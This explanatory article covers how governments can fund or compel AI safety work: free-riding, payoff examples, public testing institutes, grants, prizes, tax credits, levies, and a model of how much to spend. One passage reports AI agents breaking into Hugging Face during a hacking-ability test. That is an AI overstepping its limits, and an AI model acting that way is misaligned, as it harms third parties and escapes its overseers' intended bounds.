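# Government Instruments for AI Safety: Public Funding, Levies, Mandatory Testing and Ordered Halts

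## Why developers may invest too little in safety, and three things a government can do

Government instruments for AI safety are measures a state uses to try to increase work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, or to stop AI development it judges too dangerous. They include research grants, public testing institutes, taxes on computing power, legal duties to test models, and orders to halt a model's training or release. Most concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Safety work covers alignment research (making models act as their developers intend), testing for dangerous abilities, protecting models against theft and misuse, and not training systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

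Developers already do some safety work at their own expense. The case for government involvement rests on a claim from economics that a company weighing only its own costs and gains will do less safety work than would be best for everyone, and possibly less than the companies themselves would choose if each could count on the others to do the same.

### Public goods, free-riding and externalities

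A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and does not run out as people use it. Whiteside (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, gives the usual example of a lighthouse, whose beam warns every passing ship. For AI, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Once one laboratory publishes such a technique, every other laboratory can apply it. Only part of safety work fits the definition, because the chips and salaries behind the technique are private goods, and a company can keep a result to itself for a time.

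Free-riding means benefiting from a public good without helping to pay for it. A developer free-rides if it does no research on stopping users from tricking a model into giving dangerous instructions, then adopts the defence a rival has published. The rival paid for all of the research but got only a fraction of the benefit. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) explains that because each contributor counts only its own benefit, spending does not grow with the number of people who gain.

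An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Revaluing Care's *AI for the Common Good?* (2026) discusses what the agents did together. The episode is also an example of an externality, because Hugging Face had to deal with a breach that came out of another company's experiment.

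Together, these ideas describe a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would do better if all contributed. Developers face one if each wants the whole industry to test its models for longer but releases early because it expects the others to do so. Some collective action problems need no remedy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that a price war is one for the companies involved, but their customers benefit. Governments have a reason to step in when the companies' failure to cooperate also hurts outsiders.

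### What normally makes companies careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, begin by observing that most industries produce tolerably safe goods without any special scheme. The market, liability law and regulation account for this. Buyers pay less for products they can tell are unsafe, and companies that sell dangerous goods lose their reputation. Liability law lets injured people sue, and regulation sets minimum standards and fines companies that fall below them. Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they do not compete by skipping safety trials, most plausibly because these forces together have made skipping them too expensive.

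The paper gives several reasons why the same forces may be too weak for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model for safety any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and waiting to see which models fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Developers and regulators also lack information. An overconfident company will spend too little on precautions, and an official who cannot measure the danger may set rules that are much too strict or much too loose. AI also creates externalities. A biased tool for assessing defendants before trial harms the accused, who did not buy it, and a diffuse harm such as falling trust in online information is hard to pin on any one company. Liability is limited for the largest accidents because a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has reason to give too little weight to any harm above that sum. Regulation is hard to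 write for a technology that officials understand less well than the companies do, and the companies can move abroad. Finally, if one developer suddenly leapt far ahead of the rest, customers' reactions and lawsuits would come too late to influence it.

The point about regulation is the most dated of these, because Askell and colleagues were describing 2019 when they wrote that little regulation aimed at AI existed. Governments have acted since, though not all of their measures have lasted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 United States order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and that ended when the administration changed.

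Competition makes the weakness worse. Suppose that coming first is worth more than coming second, and that money and time spent on safety could have gone into speed. One company trims its safety budget and improves its chance of winning. Its rivals' chances fall, so they trim theirs. At the end the companies stand roughly where they would have stood had nobody trimmed, and each now has a riskier product. Askell and colleagues write the choice facing one of two companies as an inequality. It pays to be careful when

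*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, *a* is the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* its payoff if it alone is careful, *c* its payoff if it alone cuts corners, and *d* its payoff if both do. Anything that raises *p*, *a* or *b*, or lowers *c* or *d*, makes care more likely. A fine for skipping safety tests works on *c* and *d*. A subsidy for safety tests raises *a* and *b*. And if each company knows that the fine applies to its rival as well, *p* rises too.

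The argument depends on three explicit assumptions. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, although in many industries the companies that came later did better. It assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that companies care only about profit. It also assumes that developers interact only once, whereas real developers interact repeatedly and can reward or punish one another's conduct, which makes cooperation easier. A race is a collective action problem for the developers only if they would prefer the safer outcome. If they would not, the externality still gives the government a reason to act, but it should expect resistance from companies that lose by the change.

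AI companies could try to settle the matter among themselves, as companies in two American industries have done. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on its members' good will, while the operators of nuclear plants created an institute that inspects them. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate the nuclear institute the more successful, and suggest that this may be because a government regulator with real sanctions backs it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, finds that papers on race incentives largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly on whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

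The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, distinguishes situations where individual and group interests coincide from those where they diverge. They coincide when, for example, developers want a common technical platform and need only agree on which one. A race is the usual example of diverging interests. In his own summary of the review, de Neufville (2021) writes that a race is dangerous when the wish to win conflicts with the general interest in safe systems, and that a race without that conflict may bring useful products sooner. The review considers government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities as remedies, and concludes that none of them will cover every case.

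A more recent model suggests that competition does not always lower safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms add safety training of their own and then compete for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firms money but not the provider. In this model, the competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals.

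The provider, which trains the underlying model, is the company likely to invest too little in safety, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value its safety spending creates. If it charges flat subscriptions and the firms also do some safety training, it invests the optimal amount multiplied by φ^(1/(1−ρ)), where φ is its bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its training data carry over to the firms' own tasks. If both equal one half, the provider does about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they can't arrange this through one-to-one fee negotiations. Tsoy's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result concerns everyday failures. Most of the instruments in this field address the provider.

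### Five developers

In a simple example, five developers can each spend 10 on safety work whose results all of them can use. Each contribution of 10 is worth 4 to each of the five, including the developer that pays.

A developer that spends 10 alone gets back 4, so it loses 6. If all five spend, each gets back 5 × 4 = 20 and gains 10. If four are already spending, the fifth gains 16 by staying out and 10 by joining. Joining leaves a developer 6 worse off whatever the others do, so nobody spends and everyone ends at zero. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the general condition for games of this type as *bN* > 1 > *b* > 0, where *b* is what each player receives for every unit that anyone spends, and *N* is the number of players. Here *b* is 0.4 and *bN* is 2, so each unit spent returns 2 units to the group as a whole but only 0.4 to the developer that spent it.

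In the second case, an activity such as a hazardous training run earns 6 for the developer that undertakes it and imposes a loss of 3 on each of the five developers, including that one. Each developer gains a net 3 from its own run, so it goes ahead. When all five do so, each earns 6 and loses 15, ending at minus 9. A developer that alone holds back ends at minus 12, because it earns nothing and still bears the losses from the other four runs. A company can therefore favour a stop that binds everyone and decline to stop on its own. Revaluing Care quotes Anthropic, a frontier developer, as saying that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

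A government can change these payoffs in three ways. It can pay for the safety work, require each developer to bear a share of it, or forbid the harmful activity.

| Measure | Safety work: result for each developer | Harmful activity: result for each developer | Cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Government buys all five units of safety work | +20 | −9 | 50 |
| Every developer must spend 10 on safety work | +10 | −9 | 0 |
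| Government prohibits the harmful activity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Public payment leaves the developers best off, but the government does not need to cover the full cost. A subsidy of 7 for each outlay makes spending worthwhile even for a developer acting alone, because 4 + 7 exceeds 10. All five then spend, each gains 17, and the taxpayer pays 35 instead of 50. The example leaves out any benefit to the public, but in practice the public's interest in avoiding accidents would be the main reason to pay.

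Requiring each developer to pay its share costs the treasury only the enforcement. A developer that shirks while the other four pay saves 6, so the penalty must exceed 6 if detection is certain, or 12 if inspectors catch only half of all shirkers. By the same reasoning, a ban on the harmful activity needs an expected penalty above 3. Such coercion can benefit the developers it binds, as the gain of 10 in the table indicates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument for requiring frontier developers to carry insurance. After one disaster on the scale of the Three Mile Island reactor accident, every developer would lose the public's trust, so a mandate that prevented it might raise the industry's profits as well as general welfare.

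Neither public payment nor a compulsory share of safety costs affects the harmful activity in the table, because each developer still makes a net gain of 3 from it. Prohibiting the activity, however, does not produce any safety research.

How many developers a law covers matters as much as its force. If the compulsory share covers only three of the five developers, those three gain 2 each and the other two gain 12 each. If it covers only two, those two each end up 2 worse off than with no law. A ban on one developer lowers its payoff from minus 9 to minus 12, a ban on two leaves their payoffs unchanged, and a ban on three raises theirs to minus 6 each. In every case, the developers outside the law's reach, perhaps in another country, do better than those within it.

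Environmental treaties offer a parallel. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, contrasts the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which imposed trade sanctions on non-members once enough countries had joined, with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which bound 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. He cautions against crediting Montreal's success to the sanctions alone, since cheap substitutes existed for the ozone-depleting chemicals but not for fossil fuels.

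This example assumes that the five developers are identical and know exactly what safety work is worth, but real developers differ. If one of them valued its own safety work at 12, it would pay the 10 unprompted, and the other four would benefit without paying. Whether one willing developer is enough depends on the kind of good being provided.

### Whose effort counts

In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort determines how much of the good the world gets. Any one capable country can supply a defence against asteroids that protects everyone. The eradication of polio fails if a single country lets the virus survive. The climate responds to the sum of all emissions. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on countries' restraint. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) reproduces Barrett's table, including its entries on financing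 and enforcement. The four types of safety work fit into the table as follows.

| Kind of public good | Supply depends on | Closest match in AI safety | Does it need shared financing? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort, by one party or a coalition | Alignment research | Yes, if several supply it together | Not normally |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Testing | Yes | Yes |
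| Weakest link | The least effort anyone makes | Security | In some cases | Usually |
| Mutual restraint | Parties not doing something | Restraint from dangerous training | No | Yes |

Alignment research is the same kind of good as asteroid defence to the extent that, once somebody has found a method, it is available to everyone. Wulfsohn puts the technical problems of controlling a highly capable system in this category, and Blomquist and colleagues do the same for breakthroughs in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a given property. The research may still need support, because, as Anomaly observes, even a good that one party could profitably supply alone tends to be undersupplied when each capable party would rather another paid. Developers also have to use the method, and if that is costly, the free-riding problem arises again.

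Testing is closer to a total effort, because each evaluation adds to what everyone knows about how models fail. Blomquist and colleagues place the joint development of assessment standards in this class. The fit is loose, since even many careful tests of other models give little protection against a model that nobody tested. Security is the best candidate for a weakest link. If several developers hold models of similar ability, a thief needs to break into only one, so extra guards at the best-protected company achieve very little. Restraint from dangerous training directly matches Barrett's last kind. Wulfsohn applies it to countries that might race to build a superintelligent system, and stresses that the incentive to abandon restraint is strong.

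Two qualifications apply. First, Barrett wrote about sovereign states, which no higher authority can command. A national government can command the companies on its territory, so enforcement at home is easier than his table implies, but the difficulties he describes apply fully when developers are in several countries. Second, alignment research may also advance capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which better interpretability may help overseers to supervise a model and also help engineers to build a more powerful one. Tools for detecting harmful output, shutdown mechanisms and incident response procedures are easier to separate from capability research. In the example, safety spending that also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner is worth less than 4 to the other developers, and may leave them worse off.

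The columns on financing and enforcement are the useful ones for a government. Public funding addresses a shortage of money. If the problem is that someone will defect, funding helps only to the extent that it buys compliance, and compulsion is the more direct remedy.

### From three kinds of action to the instruments

| What the government does | Instruments | Where it fits best | Who pays first |
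|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for safety work | Direct funding: grants, public institutes, computing time, prizes, tax relief | Alignment research, shared testing tools | Taxpayers, or developers if a levy supplies the money |
| Makes developers share the cost | Levies (in money); mandatory testing (in kind) | Testing, minimum security | Developers |
| Compels developers to stop | Halt orders (one named developer); pauses (every developer, for a class of training runs) | Restraint from dangerous training | Developers that must stop, and customers who must wait |

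A levy is a compulsory payment, which a law might base on a developer's revenue or on the computing power it uses. Mandatory testing also makes each developer contribute a share, but by evaluating its model or submitting to an audit at its own expense. If five developers each pay a levy of 10, officials choose what research to buy with the 50 and from whom. Under mandatory testing, each developer instead spends its 10 on its own product, and officials must check that the work is genuine.

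Other ways of dividing the subject are just as defensible as this division into three. LibreTexts' *Collective Action Problems* holds that governments solve such problems mainly by coercion, forcing people to contribute to public goods and limiting their use of common resources. A levy is an example of the first and a prohibition of the second. The lecture notes *Externalities* sort policies into direct commands, which would include mandatory testing and halt orders, and market-based incentives, which would include levies. De Neufville and Baum's list of three includes private markets and self-organisation, which the table above leaves out, and some writers think safety should depend mainly on markets and liability.

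The row an instrument belongs in can also depend on its design. Economists call a tax corrective when it makes those who cause a harm take account of its cost to others. In the example, one run of the hazardous activity costs the other four developers a total of 12. A tax of 12 per run turns the developer's gain of 3 into a loss of 9, so the activity stops, as it would under a ban. Any tax above 3 would also stop it. A levy designed this way belongs with the measures that stop things, but a flat fee of 10 on every developer, whatever it does, would leave the hazardous runs as profitable as before.

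Mandatory testing is similarly tied to the power to halt development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research, especially the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, is far less useful where nobody can halt or steer development, because finding a danger then changes nothing. On that view, spending on testing and a legal power to order halts are complements, and a government that has only the tests gets less for its money than it seems. The argument is weaker for research whose results developers would adopt willingly, such as a cheap method that makes models safer and more reliable.

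Levies and public funding are the most closely linked, because a levy can raise the money that public funding spends. Tsoy finds that audits and fines raise safety without public money but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both safety and profits but need financing, part of which could come from higher taxes on the companies. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers pay fees into a government insurance programme, which would use part of the revenue to top up their voluntary contributions to safety research projects.

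The top-up would follow a formula from *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, under which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives 10, the project gets 10 and no top-up. If five developers give 2 each, it gets (5 × √2)² = 50, of which the fund supplies 40. The formula directs public money towards work that many developers value, where free-riding does the most damage. But one contributor could abuse it by posing as five, or five could agree to back one another's projects. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against both.

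## Paying for safety work from public funds

A government that pays for safety work first has to decide what to buy. It can buy research, such as new ways to stop a model from deceiving its operators, which any developer can then use. This helps when nobody knows how to make a model safe. It can buy evaluation capacity, meaning staff and equipment to test models for dangerous abilities, which helps when officials cannot tell how dangerous a model is. Or it can buy computing time for university researchers and non-profits, most of whom cannot afford experiments on large models. This helps when capable people outside the companies have ideas to test.

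The government then has to choose who does the work. It can employ scientists, give grants to outsiders, offer prizes, or reduce the tax bills of developers that do the work themselves.

### Public institutes

A public institute can examine rival companies' models with the same methods and handle findings too dangerous to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models.

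The UK's science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing operations. The £240 million for those four years is less than half a percent of the £55.4 billion of research spending in the same plan. HM Treasury has since promised the institute another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread evenly over the four years, this would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £90 million.

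The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the congressional statement on the 2026 budget, which directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million to the centre. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the centre's current funding at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. The increase would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and for analysing leading Chinese models. The same request would cut NIST's total budget, excluding projects directed by members of Congress, from $1,184 million to $854 million.

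Some members of Congress want to go further and establish the centre in law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would do this and authorise $300 million over three years. Later that month a House committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The legislation was still pending on 24 November, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), and Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Even if it passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budgets, because a law of this kind only authorises spending.

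| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 | Planned in October 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute, addition | £120 million | Announced in October 2026 |
| Alignment Project (UK-led research grants) | Over £27 million | Awarded in the first round |
| US centre, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| US centre, 2027 | $28 million | Requested by the administration |
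| US centre, 2027 to 2029 | $100 million a year | Proposed in a bill pending in November 2026 |

The European Union's AI Office also assesses models, but its budget is not directly comparable because the office enforces the AI Act too.

These sums are small compared with what developers spend on making models more capable. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, a developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, which is 50 times the US centre's $10 million budget. The US government itself spends far more on using AI than on testing it. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports a $5 billion pledge, 500 times the centre's annual budget.

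A public institute also depends on the government of the day. By October 2026 the US centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale*, which retells an Associated Press report, adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders have no way to check whether the critics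 are right if the institute publishes nothing.

### Grants and computing time

Grants suit a field in which nobody knows which idea will work, because officials can back many ideas at once. The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs with a coalition of public and private funders, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Individual grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 smaller grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting systems such as financial markets and healthcare.

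OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. Companies are therefore willing to pay something into a common fund for work that their rivals can use, but these sums are still consistent with the free-riding argument that companies will pay too little.

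The usual weakness of grants is that they are temporary, and a university can't build a permanent research group on a single round. Applications to the Alignment Project have closed, and the AI Security Institute thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to make other academic grants. Grants also don't require developers to adopt what the researchers find.

Safety researchers also need computing time. When the Alignment Project began, DIGIT reported that it would offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could supply two-thirds of the lab's resources, valued at prices they set themselves. Officials who rely on donated credits may hesitate to criticise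 the donors. A publicly funded supercomputer such as Isambard-AI avoids this problem but costs more public money.

### Prizes and recognition

A prize costs its sponsor nothing until somebody succeeds, and officials do not have to guess who that will be. But it needs a target that judges can check. Judges could test whether a method detects hidden instructions in models that the entrants have never seen, but they could not check whether an entrant had made AI safe. Entrants have to pay their own costs until they win, which favours rich companies. The UK's autumn 2026 budget includes a £15 million AI Challenge Prize, but techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that it will focus on healthcare first.

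Recognition without money might also work. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a presidential medal for breakthroughs in AI safety, awarded to perhaps three organisations a year if they publish some of their methods. Arbel's model is the Baldrige award for quality in American business, which carries no cash. An analysis commissioned by NIST, which runs the award, put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. He also cites a US workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average. Neither figure is strong evidence that the honour itself changes behaviour, since well-run companies are the most likely to apply.

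### Tax relief

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its spending on an approved activity from its tax bill. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 paper by University of Alabama legal scholars Eyal and Arbel, proposes credits for developers that do safety research and for buyers that choose safe AI products. Developers that broke safety standards would pay escalating tax penalties, which would fund public safety research.

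Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the proposal, writes that a developer could claim the research credit for verifiable spending on alignment research, testing models against attack, interpretability or training staff in secure design. The developer would have to repay the benefit if its systems later caused a serious safety failure. Buyers would get a credit, similar to those for electric cars, for systems that met standards from bodies such as NIST. In the 2026 version of the proposal, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel combine the research credit and the incentives for buyers with public safety programmes financed by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

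The precedent is a 1983 US tax credit for research on "orphan" drugs, which treat diseases too rare to be profitable. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money and the credit changed what they spent it on. He sees the same problem in AI. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave it only 1% to 2%. A credit would matter when a research director decides which team gets the next batch of chips.

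The comparison with drugs is weakest on measurement, because drug approval is a clear end point and AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Eyal and Arbel accept this, and would begin with broad categories of spending and refine them later. Tax officials would then be paying for effort rather than results, in a field where they have little expertise.

The size of the credit matters as much as its definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25% credit in *AI Security Tax Incentives* (2025). In the earlier example of five developers, each developer gets back 4 of every 10 it spends on safety, so spending pays only if a subsidy provides more than 6, and a 25% credit provides 2.5. The credit would change decisions only about work where a developer already expects to recover at least three-quarters of the cost. That probably includes reliability improvements that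 customers notice, but not research that mainly benefits rivals or the public. A credit is also worth little to a company with no taxable profit, unless the government pays it out in cash.

### Judging the result

Governments fund safety work to lower the chance of harm, which nobody can observe directly, so officials have to use substitute measures. The right measure depends on what they funded. They can judge a testing institute by whether developers fixed the faults it found, a grant for a shutdown mechanism by whether any developer installed it, and a tax credit by how much more companies spent on safety than they would have without it.

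Test scores alone are a poor substitute. Arbel notes that results on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may show only that the model is more capable. Comparing models of similar ability would help separate safety from capability. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor's criticism of earlier tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He said the tests checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missed errors it made on the way.

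Measuring outcomes also matters for the institute's future budget, because DSIT intends to move research money away from programmes that do not deliver the expected outcomes. If the institute cannot show outcomes, it may lose money to programmes whose results are easier to count.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, bases the budget on what a lower risk of extinction would be worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head.

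In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a fixed period. Spending removes part of the risk, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before.

| Input | Symbol | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | *δ*₀ | 1% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | *φ* | 50% |
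| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | *ξ* | 50% |
| Length of the period | *T* | 10 years |
| Value of a life | *V*, once adjusted | $10 million |

The best share of income to spend each year, *s*, satisfies

*e*^(*αs*) = *α* · *φ* · *δ*₀ · *V* · (1 − *s*)²

where *α* = −*T* · ln(1 − *ξ*) measures how well spending works. The factor (1 − *s*)² reflects the assumption that giving up another dollar hurts more as people have less left to consume.

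In the baseline case, the calculation of *V* starts with ten million dollars, which is about 180 times average yearly consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the risk arrives, which reduces 180 to 135. Discounting the future at about 1% a year reduces it to 122, which is *V*. With *ξ* at one half and *T* at 10, *α* is 6.93. Multiplying 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 gives 4.23, so the equation becomes *e*^(6.93*s*) = 4.23 × (1 − *s*)². Both sides equal about 3 when *s* is 0.158. Society should therefore spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

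The figure of 4.23 is the value of the first dollar spent, so if that value is below 1, it is best to spend nothing. A starting risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would reduce it to 0.42. Jones also changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
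| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Spending is lower than in the baseline when the money is less effective, because it is less worth spending, and also when the money is more effective, because less of it is enough.

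Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and between the two in only about 2%. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Every budget described above is between zero and 1% of GDP, so in nearly all runs current spending is either far too low or wasted.

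That conclusion depends on an untested assumption about how much risk spending can eliminate. The simulations assume that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk. Even at 99%, eliminating half of the removable risk would cost about 15% of a year's GDP, or nearly $5 trillion. The model leaves out the possibility that a few tens of billions of dollars, spent on the right research, would eliminate most of the removable risk. If that is possible, the right budget could be well below 1% of GDP, though still far above $10 million.

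The model also does not specify what the money buys. Jones compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But that output was lost because people stayed at home, which is more like slowing AI development than funding research. The model does not specify which country should pay, either. Each government would benefit from the others' spending, so governments can free-ride just as developers can.

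Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risks. The case for spending more therefore does not depend on this one model or on concern for distant generations. The model gives stronger support for a large increase from today's level than for any particular percentage.

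### Would developers have paid anyway?

Public money can crowd out private money when a company stops paying for something that the government provides. Suppose one of the five developers values its safety work enough to spend the 10 anyway. If the government buys all five units of safety work, it pays 50 for only 40 of additional work, and that developer keeps the 10 it would have spent.

DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money attracts, on average, £2 of private research money, which suggests that public funding doesn't simply displace private spending. But that average covers all kinds of British research, much of which may have little in common with AI safety. A more specific reply is that developers spend so little on safety, relative to capability, that there isn't much to displace. This is convincing for research whose benefits go mostly to others, but less convincing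 for a company's testing of its own products, which customers and the threat of lawsuits already encourage.

Governments can also write rules against crowding out. Under the American proposal for a 25% credit, a company would qualify only if it spent more on AI security research than in the previous year and published its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The cost to the government depends on whether the credit covers all of a company's spending or only the increase. If a developer raises its spending from $100 million to $101 million, a credit on the increase costs $250,000, while a credit on the whole amount costs $25.25 million for the same extra $1 million of research. A company could also cut its spending in one year to qualify in the next, so an average over several years would be a better baseline.

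Public funding can displace companies' safety staff as well as their safety spending. Some of the AI Security Institute's staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If they would otherwise have done safety work there, part of the institute's work replaces work the companies would have done. The move may still be worthwhile, because at the institute they can study several companies' models instead of one.

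### Research that also makes models stronger

Some safety research also advances AI capabilities, so a government that funds it could speed up the technology it is worried about. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work.

Arbel takes the problem seriously but doubts that companies would deliberately exploit a tax credit. He argues that they already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense, and that discovery would damage their reputation. He and his co-author also propose audits. These points address fraud better than they address research that advances both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could lower its taxes by calling that work safety research,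 without any elaborate scheme.

A tax credit leaves the choice of project to the company, which will prefer projects that also improve its products. This is less of a problem with grants, because officials choose the topics before they pay and can favour work that does little for capability.

### The incentive to race

The most serious objection is that funding doesn't remove the reward for coming first. In the interview with Gilson, Jones describes how a company may justify joining the race by arguing that it will go on anyway and that the company might be safer than its rivals. Cheaper safety research gives such a company no reason to slow down.

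A subsidy can also reduce safety. Jensen et al. (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that subsidising a developer often improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more so. One plausible reason is that the money makes the developer more competitive, and its rivals cut precautions to keep up. A subsidy for safety research can also free money for other uses. A developer that receives $25 million for research it had already planned to fund can spend $25 million more on chips.

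Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that their tax credit would make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They present this as an advantage because it might allow the credit to pass in a country that sees itself as racing China. Arbel's stronger argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety rules. Research funded now would help regulators work out later what they can reasonably demand, and would give courts a standard of care for judging whether a developer was careless.

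That is a good reason to start funding early, provided the results are public. A published defence makes it cheaper for every developer to take precautions, whereas paying one company may only help it get ahead of its competitors.

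## Setting a levy: what it falls on, how much it takes, who receives it

A government can pay for safety work through a levy on AI companies or their customers rather than through general taxation. It then has to decide what the levy falls on (its base), what rate to charge and who receives the money.

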